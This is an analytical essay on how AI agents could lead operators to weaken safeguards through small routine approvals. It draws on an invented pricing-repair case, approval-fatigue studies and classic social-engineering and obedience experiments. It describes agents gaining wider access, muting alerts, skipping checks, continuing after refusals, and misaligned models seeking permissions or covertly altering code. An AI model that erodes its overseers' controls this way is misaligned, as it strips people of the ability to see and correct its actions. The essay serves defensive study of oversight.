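# How easily an AI system could get its operators to weaken safeguards in small steps

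## What a small enabling action is and why it matters

A small enabling action is a step that looks routine to the person taking it but removes or weakens a safeguard on an AI agent. Approving a command or resetting a login can be one. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. Safeguards are the rules, permission limits and checks that organisations use to restrict agents. An agent that cannot lift a safeguard itself may still work with operators who can. An operator is a person who runs, supervises or works with an AI system and can change what it may do. Computer security researchers have long studied how readily people take such steps when a human intruder asks. Agents now make requests of their operators all day, so it also matters how readily operators take these steps when an agent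 asks.

In an invented case, a wholesaler uses an agent to repair the program that calculates its prices each night. Marta, the engineer in charge, has set three safeguards. The agent can edit files only in its own project folder, it must ask before running anything on the live system, and the operations team gets an alert whenever the agent's account changes live settings. All three are meant to ensure that no price changes without a person seeing it.

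On Monday the agent reports that the program reads its settings from a shared folder, and asks for permission to edit files there. The report is true, and Marta agrees. For two days the agent tests repairs, and each test produces an approval prompt, a message asking her to allow or refuse one action. By Wednesday she has answered sixty prompts for the same test program, so she agrees when the agent suggests a standing exception for it. Every run so far has been harmless, but the program acts on the shared settings, which the agent can now edit. On Friday the operations team complains that the alert has gone off forty times since Monday. The agent proposes muting it for its own account until the repair is finished, and Marta does so.

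Each reason is sound. After Monday a person still had to approve every run, and after Wednesday somebody would still have learned from the alert what had happened. By Friday evening the agent can change live prices without anyone approving the change or hearing about it. Marta would have refused that permission if the agent had asked for it outright. Instead, she made three smaller decisions that together granted it, and she took each one for housekeeping.

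### Compliance without persuasion

Marta complied three times. Compliance is doing what one is asked, whether or not one's beliefs have changed. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or wants through communication. One often happens without the other. Marta may still think the alert is useful but mute it because it is Friday and her colleagues are irritated. Someone else might be persuaded that the alert is worthless but leave it on because changing it means filling in a form.

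So a model does not have to be a gifted persuader to get a safeguard weakened. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways an AI system might manipulate a company's staff into incentives (bribes and threats), persuasion by argument or emotional appeal, and deception. All three work by influencing what the employee believes, values or stands to gain. None of them is needed when an operator approves the sixty-first prompt because the first sixty were fine.

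A recent trial shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart even afterwards. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without the participants' knowledge. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants "were persuaded or went along". Because both options were defensible and no safeguard was at stake, the 86% doesn't estimate how often operators would weaken one. The trial does show experts adopting an agent's preference at a high rate when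 the agent only made an honest case for it.

### Four routes to the same act

We can't tell from Marta's week why the agent asked. Anthropic's engineering post about its coding agent, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest error, instructions planted by an outsider, and a goal of the model's own. We can treat the first two together here because in both the agent is trying to help. Operators also loosen safeguards when no one has asked them to, so we have to add that as a further route to weaker safeguards.

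An agent can honestly request something that is a mistake, because it shares its operator's goal but misjudges what the goal requires. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such misjudgments. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, a pre-check blocked a software release and the agent tried again with the check skipped. Those agents acted without asking, but an agent with narrower permissions would have had to ask a person to approve the same mistake, and would have sincerely explained why.

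**An outside attacker can shape an agent's request.** In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent starts working for the attacker after reading them. The operator then receives a request that comes from the real agent through the usual channel but serves the attacker's purpose.

**The request may serve the model's own aim.** In this case the model is misaligned, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as having a propensity for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users or society. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a possible case in which a system used for safety research earns credibility by being helpful, presents wider access as a way to speed up the work, and answers doubts about switching off monitoring by pointing to its record. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili,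 Verma and Kelly, 2026) includes attempts to gain elevated permissions and to recruit human help among its warning signs. Anthropic wrote in its post that it did not then see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. In simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have since recorded frontier models covertly changing code and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened downstream. Both capability (what a model can do when it tries) and propensity (what it tends to do unprompted) matter for this route, and a test of one does not measure the other.

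**An operator may loosen a safeguard unasked.** Marta could have muted the alert on Monday to save herself trouble. In a small user study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants reported choosing "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts a session. These choices stay in effect afterwards, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that an always-allow setting quietly widens what the system trusts.

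Much of what researchers know about small enabling actions comes from studies of social engineering, which means getting people to give access or information by deceiving or pressuring them. Social engineers usually use a pretext, a false story that makes a request seem legitimate. This evidence applies most directly when the AI's request comes from a planted instruction or from the model's own aim, because in both cases the stated reason hides the real one. It applies only partly when the AI makes an honest mistake, since the operator still has to judge a plausible request under time pressure but there is no lie to catch. It is of almost no use for understanding safeguards that operators loosen unasked, because the studies measure how people respond to requests. Records of how people configure their tools are a better source for those cases.

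Independent verification is the standard defence against the impostor in the classic fraud. It means checking a request through a channel the requester did not supply, such as by calling back on a listed number. With a hijacked agent, this check would only confirm that the request came from the agent. The operator needs to check the reason given and the effect of the change, and the agent's own summary is not a reliable source for either.

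### From strangers to a familiar system

Most of the evidence on deceived staff concerns a stranger who makes one unusual request. Some of it comes from real intrusions and some from social engineering engagements, which are authorised tests that measure how staff respond to deceptive requests. An operator instead receives requests many times a day from a system they are supposed to work with, and nearly all of those requests are legitimate. There are still few cases of a real AI agent pressuring a person, though in 2026 one pressured a software maintainer to accept its code. Applying the older findings to operators therefore requires considering whether each difference would raise or lower the compliance rate, the share of people asked who do what was requested.

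People are probably more willing to grant requests from a familiar system than from a stranger on the telephone, who has only a few minutes to win their trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 57.0% were more willing to grant a request when experience or reputation had led them to trust the tool or its vendor.

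Having many prompts to approve also makes people pay less attention to each one, an effect called approval fatigue. Of the respondents, 33.6% admitted that they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true figure is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Reading everything carefully isn't a realistic remedy either. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

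Handling many requests also helps people notice unusual ones, because someone who sees a hundred ordinary requests a day knows what they look like. Of the respondents, 63.6% said they look harder at a request they did not expect. An approval prompt also makes it clear that the person is deciding whether to give permission, which a friendly telephone call does not. When a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, 76.6% check it more carefully, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent full administrator rights. It may also be easier to refuse a machine than a person, since nobody takes offence, although a refusal still delays any work the operator needs from the agent.

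The persistence of fraudsters and AI agents is harder to compare. A fraudster whom one employee turns down can try another, at some risk of exposure each time, whereas an agent keeps working with the person who refused it. One of the practitioners refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued the task, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

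The downward pressures apply mainly to requests that stand out. Small enabling actions by definition don't stand out, so the upward pressures seem likelier to outweigh the downward ones, and findings about strangers may well understate what a familiar agent could obtain. This is an inference from what people say they do, which tends to be more cautious than what they actually do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 35 people wrote standing rules for an agent and chose "ask me first" for 81% of them. When the agent then asked to do things beyond their instructions, they approved two thirds of the requests.

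### Reading a compliance rate

In Yan's experiment, 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assistant's tasks and seven went beyond them, and the screen described each one in plain language. The design comes close to testing honest mistakes alone. One group decided on every action, a second decided only on those a model referred to them, and a third wrote rules in advance and decided only on actions for which their rule was to ask. Everyone in the first two groups received all seven excess requests.

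| Request beyond the task | Decided every action | Model screened first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
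| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

Approval depends more on what the agent asked for than on anything else in the table. Within the first group, approval ranges from 21% to 88%, so an average over seven requests mostly reflects which seven the researcher picked. A compliance rate for "staff" or "users" therefore means little without knowing what was requested.

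The 67% figure leaves out the most cautious answers, because people in the third group who had set a rule of "never" did not see the prompts it covered. Across all 245 occasions when the agent overstepped, participants in this group approved 54%, and "allow" rules automatically let through another 6%. Counting both narrows the gap between this group and the first from 27 percentage points to 20. Studies of deceived staff have the same problem when they count only the people who answered the phone or opened the message.

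Approval can also depend on who is asking and on the setting, including whether people expect a trick. In the browser game described in Wauters (2026), *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players let through a third of these on average, though they knew it was a test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a study of approval prompts in which testers saw a single dangerous command without knowing which behaviour was being studied, and 86% approved it. The commands and the people also differed between the two studies, so the whole gap can't be attributed to alertness. But an operator at work is much closer to the second situation, because real threats are rare and unannounced.

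Finally, a rate needs a baseline. Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's post on auto mode, but we can't tell from that figure alone how often they were wrong to accept, because most of the prompts may have deserved approval. The 86% in the trial with analysts is more informative because it can be compared with the coin flip. For small enabling actions, the most useful comparison would be with the same request made without the pretext or the pressure, or with how often people make the same change when nobody asks for it. Without such a control group, a study's rate mixes the effect of asking with what people would have done anyway.

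Even a well-measured compliance rate describes only one request to one person. If each of Marta's three decisions had an independent 80% chance of favoring the agent, all three would do so with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. The agent's chances increase with more requests if it needs only one person to agree. With a compliance rate of 10% and ten operators, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both figures are only rough guides because real decisions are not independent. Colleagues warn each other, and one approval can make the next seem natural.

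## Callers who asked employees to change a password or install software

In 2001, 2004 and 2007, auditors telephoned employees of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and asked them to change their passwords to ones the auditors suggested. The auditors worked for the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS. Office workers change passwords often, so the request sounds routine, but a caller who has chosen the new password and knows the login name can log in as the employee. Few tests come closer to measuring how often people will take a small step that weakens security when a stranger asks once.

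### The tax agency's password calls

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005) gives the fullest account of the method, as used in the 2004 round. The auditors chose 100 people by judgement, not at random, from 68,083 employees who had network access and worked outside the computing and security departments. Each caller posed as a help desk worker and asked the employee to help fix a network problem. Agency rules forbade staff to share passwords and required them to accept a new one only in a sealed envelope. Staff had to confirm every year that they knew their security responsibilities.

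In August 2001, 71 of 100 IRS employees agreed to change their passwords in a similar test that the auditors ran with a contractor. In December 2004, 35 of 100 agreed. In the 2007 test, 61 of 102 agreed, including managers and a contractor, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Computer Security Problems Found at IRS* (2007).

The auditors described the 2004 result as an improvement of about 50 percent. Three years later they wrote that the agency's corrective actions "have not been effective", as CBS News reported in *Official: IRS Computer Security Is Lax*. In random samples of this size, a rise from 35% to 60% would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the auditors picked people by hand in 2004, and some callers may have been more convincing. Timing could also explain the dip. The agency held its Computer Security Awareness Week from 29 November to 3 December 2004,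 so the December calls reached staff during that week or within a month of it. If staff still remembered the reminder, 35% was unusually low and the usual rate is nearer to 60 or 70%.

The 35 people who complied in 2004 gave the auditors several reasons. Some didn't know the password rules or had never heard of social engineering. Some were glad to assist the help desk in any way they could, and others were having network trouble that day, so the call made sense to them. A few had doubts and looked up the caller in the agency's address book. They couldn't find the name, which the auditors had invented, but changed the password anyway. Others hesitated until their own managers told them to go ahead.

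The employees who searched the address book had checked the caller's identity independently and found that the caller wasn't listed, but they didn't treat this as a reason to stop. The managers' approval was weaker protection than it looks, because a manager who hears about a call from an employee presumably knows only what the caller told the employee. An organisation that requires two people to approve an AI agent's request would have the same problem if both relied on the agent's explanation.

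Ignorance of the rules explains only part of the result. When the auditors revealed the test, some employees who had complied admitted they had known they shouldn't share a password. "Most everyone knew they weren't supposed to do it," a spokesman told the trade publication Datamation.

HotHardware's *IRS Vulnerable To Social Engineering* reports that only eight of the 102 employees called in 2007 contacted the auditors, the inspector general's investigators or the agency's computer security staff to check on the call. Even if all eight were among the 41 who did not change their passwords, 33 people refused the caller without telling any of those offices, which protected their own accounts but left the caller free to try other employees.

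### Office keys and a program to install

Unlike the auditors, researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands had a comparison group, because they warned some employees about social engineering before testing them. *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015) describes how 31 people playing the offender visited 118 employees in their offices and asked for their office keys. Of the unwarned employees, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of the warned ones. Bullée's doctoral thesis, *Experimental social engineering* (2017), gives results for a larger sample of 162, in which 58.6% of the unwarned employees and the same 37.0% of the warned ones complied.

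When the visitor asked for one key, staff often handed over the whole ring, including their home and car keys, according to the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017). Presumably that was easier than taking one key off. Operators are similarly tempted to give an agent access to a whole folder when that is quicker than picking out the file it needs.

Half of the offenders also used authority to press their request, and this made no significant difference. Bullée found no effect in the larger sample either, though neither sample is big enough to rule out a modest effect. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) reports that phishing emails appealing to authority did worse than those using other kinds of pressure, and attributes this to a weak scenario. The IRS employees who were eager to help had responded to someone claiming to work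 at the help desk, a job that made the request appropriate. A claim to authority doesn't necessarily make a request appropriate.

*Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) tested a request closer to one an AI agent might make. Four bachelor students telephoned 48 researchers in one university building on a Monday. They claimed that the person's computer was sending out spam and offered to solve the problem in a few minutes if the person downloaded and ran a program from a website. The program was harmless, but the people who ran it couldn't have known that. Those who complied thought they were fixing a security problem, so even a conscientious employee had a reason to say yes. The Dutch fraud help desk had already received 4,000 reports since 2011 of a similar scam, in which callers claimed to work for Microsoft.

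One or two weeks before the calls, staff in randomly chosen departments had received a leaflet about how scammers work and how to spot them, and a card holder with a printed reminder to verify requests and report incidents.

| Warning | Employees called | Installed the program |
|---|---|---|
| None, or none remembered | 26 | 12 (46%) |
| One week earlier | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 11 | 6 (55%) |

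Bullée and colleagues conclude that awareness campaigns reduce vulnerability only in the short term. They may well be right, but the evidence from these calls is thin. Using a chi-squared test, they report a significant difference between the one-week group and each of the other two. Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small better, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for both comparisons, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Two more installations in the one-week group would have tripled its rate to 27%.

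The way the researchers formed the groups can also make the warning look more effective than it was. After each call they asked whether the person remembered the leaflet, and they counted anyone who didn't as unwarned, even if that person's department had received it. People who remember a security leaflet are probably more careful to begin with. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends an intention-to-treat analysis for workplace experiments, which keeps people in the group they were assigned to whatever happens afterwards.

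All 11 people in the two-week group remembered the leaflet, but six of them installed the program anyway. Like many of the IRS employees, those six had the relevant knowledge and didn't act on it. Across the 92 telephone calls in Bullée's thesis, 40% of the unwarned employees and 17.2% of the warned ones installed the program. The thesis also concludes that the protection from a warning is short-lived. If it does fade within weeks, that would fit the IRS's low rate in December 2004 and its return to 60% by 2007.

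*Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's article for the research centre CREST, describes a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands. None thought they would install software for an unknown caller, and 3% thought they would hand a stranger their office key. In the experiments, 40% of unwarned employees installed the software and 59% handed over their key. This gap is a reason to be sceptical of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey who said they would never give an AI agent full administrator rights.

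### Which features of a call moved the rate

The callers in these tests mostly kept to one story, so the results can't show which parts of it mattered. Tu, Doupé and colleagues varied the story in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019). Over one working week in March 2017, an automatic dialler rang 3,000 work telephones at Arizona State University with ten versions of a recorded message, each going to 300 numbers. The recording asked people to press a key to continue and then enter the last four digits of their Social Security number, which US employers use for tax and payroll.

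For ethical reasons, the researchers recorded that someone had entered digits but not the digits themselves. Some people typed false numbers, so the researchers subtracted anyone who said afterwards that the call hadn't convinced them. They called the remainder "possibly tricked". Across the ten versions, this group ranged from 0.33% to 10.33% of the phone numbers dialled. The table below shows their comparisons, with p-values they adjusted for seven tests.

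| Feature | Lower rate | Higher rate | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed caller and story | Tax agency: 3 of 600 (0.5%) | University payroll office: 39 of 600 (6.5%) | below 0.001 |
| Area code | Washington: 2 of 300 (0.7%) | Toll-free: 12 of 300 (4.0%) | 0.04 |
| Gender of voice | Male: 2 of 300 (0.7%) | Female: 10 of 300 (3.3%) | 0.10 |
| Type of voice | Synthetic: 2 of 300 (0.7%) | Human: 6 of 300 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
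| Motive | Reward: 19 of 600 (3.2%) | Fear: 23 of 600 (3.8%) | 0.53 |
| Name on the display | None: 21 of 300 (7.0%) | Office name: 31 of 300 (10.3%) | 0.59 |
| Accent | Indian: 3 of 300 (1.0%) | American: 6 of 300 (2.0%) | 0.63 |

Who the caller claimed to be made by far the biggest difference. Callers who said they were from the university's payroll office, which the researchers had invented, were 13 times as successful as those who said they were from the tax agency. Most people who explained why they disbelieved the tax calls said the agency doesn't phone people this way. Those who believed the payroll calls mentioned getting paid or said they trusted their work phone. Because the researchers changed the caller and the story together, we can't separate the effect of a familiar office from the effect of a plausible reason.

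Showing an office name on the caller ID raised the rate from 7.0% to 10.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. For the displayed name, then, the data don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that a faked caller ID is the key factor. The area code had a clearer effect, though a smaller one than the claimed identity. A synthetic voice was not a significant handicap even in 2017, but only eight people in total were possibly tricked in that comparison, so it could have missed a real difference.

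Two people said they believed the call partly because it asked for only four digits. Two others became suspicious for the same reason, since a real payroll office would have needed the whole number. A small request can therefore make someone suspicious if they know what the task requires.

These rates are much lower than the tax agency's 60%, but they have a different denominator. The IRS figures include only employees whom a caller reached, while most of the Arizona calls went to voicemail. In the most successful version, 60 of the 300 people pressed the key to continue, and 31 of those 60 (52%) were possibly tricked. Dividing by 300 counts people who never answered as refusals, and dividing by 60 leaves out those who hung up because they didn't believe the message. The rate among people who heard the message is therefore somewhere between 10% and 52%. A live caller might also have tricked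 more people than a recording did. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson point out that people in a live conversation feel pressed to respond before they have time to think.

At the university in Arizona, the journalism school spotted the calls within three hours and later emailed a warning to its own staff, but it didn't tell the university's help desk, which was ready to receive reports. The school had less than 2% of the telephones in the sample, and Tu and colleagues saw no significant drop in the number of people who went along with the calls.

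### Why testing companies' figures disagree

Companies that sell social engineering engagements publish results from far more people than any of these trials, but their figures are hard to interpret. For example, although Infosecurity Magazine reported data from the security firm Positive Technologies under the headline *17% of Workers Fall for Social Engineering Attacks*, the 17% is a share of 3,332 test messages, not of workers. It counts the messages that would have led to the takeover of a workstation had they been real. Another figure, 27%, is the share of recipients who clicked a link, so the two percentages measure different acts and have different denominators.

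Other percentages in the article are even harder to interpret. Of the employees who wrote back to the testers, 88% worked outside IT. We can learn little from this about who is more vulnerable unless we know what share of all recipients worked outside IT, as the great majority of employees do in most companies. The article also reports that 71% of employees replied to messages on Facebook, but doesn't give the number who received one.

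Even with a consistent denominator, the figures wouldn't be representative. The clients are companies that chose to pay for a test, perhaps because they were worried about their staff or because a regulator required it. The testers also have an incentive to choose pretexts that work. In the Positive Technologies data, the rate was 38% for subject lines about firing and 25% for those about bonuses, so a firm's average depends on its mix of messages.

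Results from other companies vary. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* reports that Cofense recorded risky behaviour in 12% of cases after sending 135 million test emails in 2017 and 2018. Keepnet's *Vishing Statistics 2026* cites a median click rate of about 2% for phone-based simulations. These numbers may all be correct, but none can be used as an estimate of the chance that an operator will weaken a safeguard when asked.

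Comparisons within one company's data are more useful than the overall rates. Positive Technologies reports a rate of 11% for messages from invented companies and 33% for messages from the account of a real company and person. The difference agrees with the Arizona finding about familiar senders, although the testers may have used the two kinds of message on different clients.

### What the old trials can tell us about operators

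The tax agency and Twente trials show that a single request from a stranger is often enough to get employees to weaken security. Between 35% and 71% of the employees whom the auditors called gave up control of their accounts, and around half of unwarned Twente staff handed over keys or ran an unknown program. The callers had no earlier relationship with the employees and offered no reward. They needed a plausible job and a task that sounded like maintenance. The trials don't show how much the deception added, because nobody measured how many employees would have agreed to an honest version of the request.

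The trials are also old. Schneier (2005) commented in *Social Engineering and the IRS* that two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, would greatly reduce the problem the auditors had found. With it, a changed password alone no longer opens the account. Intruders have since responded with much the same method, asking help desks to reset the second proof as well.

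People may also trust callers less than they did. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, telephone scenarios succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 48.3% for phishing emails, and the most common reason for refusing was scepticism or distrust. But 6.6% is probably too low for real calls, because the participants were responding to scenarios in a study, and the Dutch survey shows that people can be very bad at predicting their own behaviour.

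More recent tests with AI callers don't suggest that the problem has gone away. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), an AI caller got sensitive information from 124 of 240 participants (52%). The rate fell, but not to zero, as the researchers told participants more explicitly to protect the information. The participants were playing a role and had no secrets of their own to lose, which may have made them more willing to talk. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,100 people about recordings or transcripts of scam calls. According to a post on the study, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, how persuasive the caller seemed best predicted compliance, whether people thought the caller was human or an AI.

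An operator who has learned to distrust unknown callers may not distrust a coding agent that the company has installed. Like the payroll office in the Arizona calls, the agent belongs to the organisation and has an obvious reason to ask. Tu and colleagues mention one earlier test in which women asked 50 employees who already knew them as colleagues for their online banking usernames and passwords, and 32% of the employees handed them over. That rate is lower than in most of the trials with strangers, but a request for a bank login is far more alarming than a request for a temporary password change.

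## Obeying an improper order from a doctor, an experimenter or a robot

The employees whom the tax auditors called had little reason for alarm, because a new password looks harmless. In a 1966 study by Charles Hofling and colleagues, a doctor whom the nurses had never met telephoned the ward and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Nearly all of the nurses set about giving it, even though they had a printed warning in their hands.

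### An overdose ordered by telephone

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith rang 22 nurses on night duty and asked each one to look in the medicine cabinet for Astroten, a drug the researchers had invented. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, but Dr Smith told the nurse to give a patient 20 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The pills were placebos, and an observer hiding on the ward stopped each nurse before any patient took one.

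The nurses had several reasons to refuse. They couldn't confirm who Dr Smith was, and hospital rules forbade giving medicine on a telephoned instruction. The drug wasn't on the ward's stock list, and the dose was double the stated maximum. Yet 21 of the 22 went to give it. Only one asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

The researchers also described the call to 33 nurses at another hospital, 21 of them students, and asked what they would have done. All the students and ten of the twelve graduates said they would have refused. That is 94% of the group, compared with the 5% of nurses who refused when they received the call. The groups differed in that most of those questioned were less experienced and had no doctor waiting on the line, and people tend to present themselves well in questionnaires, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. The Dutch academics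 in Bullée's survey also overestimated their own resistance.

The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour of the call. About half of the 21 who complied hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. A larger warning on the box might have helped the nurses who missed the limit, but it wouldn't have helped those who read it and deferred. Operators can likewise approve a command without reading it, or read it, see that it touches the live system and assume that the agent must have a reason.

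The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed if a nurse refused. Staff broke the rule so often that they had no reason to see one more breach as a warning sign. Hofling's result may therefore be due as much to habit as to the doctor's authority.

### The same order with a familiar drug

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson rang 18 hospital nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. The caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital, and the nurses were free to talk to their colleagues. Only two of the 18 were prepared to give the overdose.

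Both studies were small, but if their true compliance rates were equal, the probability of a gap this large would be below one in ten million (Fisher's exact test). The true rate was probably between 77% and nearly 100% in Hofling's conditions, and between 1% and 35% in Rank and Jacobson's.

Nurses in both studies received the same kind of improper order by telephone. Almost all of them complied in Hofling's study and almost none did in Rank and Jacobson's, so the compliance rate depends at least as much on the circumstances as on the people. Either study alone would give the misleading impression that nurses generally obey or generally refuse such orders from doctors.

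The usual summary of Rank and Jacobson's study is that 2 of 18 nurses tried to give the drug. *A Behavioural Study of Obedience in Health Professional Students* (Violato, 2021) adds that twelve of the nurses went and got it, and that ten of those twelve then tried to double-check the dose and the order. So two thirds of the nurses began to comply, but most of them stopped to check before giving the drug. An approval prompt usually leaves no time for this, because the agent runs the command as soon as the operator agrees, and an operator who has second thoughts a minute later may be too late to stop it.

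Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so we can only reason about which mattered. Familiarity with the drug looks like the strongest candidate because it bears on both explanations Hofling's nurses gave. A nurse who has often given Valium knows the usual dose and would notice a wrong one without studying the box. The nurse also knows what an overdose does, and can't so easily assume that the doctor has some special reason for ordering it.

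Access to colleagues probably helped the nurses who tried to check, since it gave them someone to ask. The effect of the doctor's name is less clear. A familiar name should make people more trusting, as the payroll office did in the Arizona calls, and if it did here, the other two changes outweighed it. But nurses could also ring a real doctor back, which they couldn't do with Dr Smith. Nursing may also have changed in the eleven years between the two publications.

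### Thirty switches

Dr Smith made one request, but in the best-known experiments on obedience, run by the Yale University psychologist Stanley Milgram, an experimenter made a long series of them. Volunteers believed they were helping with a study of memory. Each played a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every mistake, using thirty switches that went from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Whenever a teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. In the first version, according to *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, every participant went to at least 300 volts and 65% went to 450.

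Few people expect this result. Psychiatrists who read Milgram's plan predicted a rate about 500 times too low. Simply Psychology describes a 2025 study by Mazzocco and colleagues in which 414 adults predicted how people would behave in Milgram's laboratory. They expected far less obedience than he found, and less from themselves than from others. Telling half of them the real figure, 65%, made no significant difference to what they predicted for themselves. Giving operators alarming statistics may therefore do little to make them doubt their own judgement.

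The small steps between shocks may explain Milgram's result, as many people believe, but his experiments didn't test this. Each shock is barely stronger than the last, so someone who has pressed the fourteenth switch has no obvious reason to refuse the fifteenth. A related idea is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which a small request makes a larger one easier to grant. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists all 23 versions of the experiment that Milgram ran, and none of them varied the size of the steps. Nobody knows how many participants would have pressed a 450-volt switch if the experimenter had started there.

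In one version of Milgram's experiment, participants used the same machine but chose the level of each shock themselves, and one in 40 reached 450 volts. This shows that the steps weren't enough, since few participants climbed to the top unless someone kept directing them upwards.

Packer's *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2008) combined eight of the experiments and found that people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. Refusals did not rise in the same way as the learner expressed more pain. In experiments where more people stopped at 150 volts, fewer continued to the highest voltage, and stopping at any other voltage did not predict the outcome this way.

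The tenth switch added the same 15 volts as every other, but the learner then withdrew his consent. Packer suggests that those who stopped thought his right to leave outweighed the experimenter's orders. A series of small enabling actions may contain no comparable moment. Marta removed her safeguards one by one, and nobody asked her to stop. The only complaint that week was from the operations team about the alert.

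Packer's finding is also relevant to Jerry Burger's 2009 replication. To protect participants from distress, Burger ended the experiment at 150 volts, once it was clear whether they would go on. About 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in the equivalent version of Milgram's experiment. Of those who passed 150 volts in Milgram's version, 79% continued to the end. Alan Elms, who assisted Milgram in 1961 and is quoted in Medical Xpress' *Replicating Milgram* (2008), cautioned that absolute levels of obedience can't be compared directly between an experiment that stops at 150 volts and one that goes to 450. Burger's result suggests that people in the 2000s were nearly as willing as Milgram's participants to pass the critical point, but any estimate of how many would have gone to 450 volts is extrapolated from Milgram's results.

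### What changed the rate in Milgram's laboratory

Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of the versions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the end. This percentage varied widely between versions. The table shows the versions closest to an operator's circumstances.

| What Milgram changed | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (learner in the next room, protests audible) | 25 of 40 (63%) |
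| Someone else gave the shocks while the participant read out the questions | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Two fellow teachers urged the participant on | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Two fellow teachers refused to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Two experimenters gave opposite instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The experimenter left and could be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| The experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (38%) |
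| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The participant chose the level of shock | 1 of 40 (3%) |

Participants complied most when they only read out the questions and someone else pressed the switch. An operator who approves a command is in a similar position, since the agent carries it out. The operator has a larger role, because the command can't run without approval, but both the operator and the participant can feel that someone else is performing the act.

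The learner's distance matters for a similar reason. Fewer people kept giving shocks when they could see him, and fewer still (30%) when they had to hold his hand to a metal plate. An operator who mutes an alert doesn't see anyone it might hurt. If the change harms a customer, it will do so somewhere else and probably weeks later. In this respect, refusing was easier for Milgram's participants than it is for an operator.

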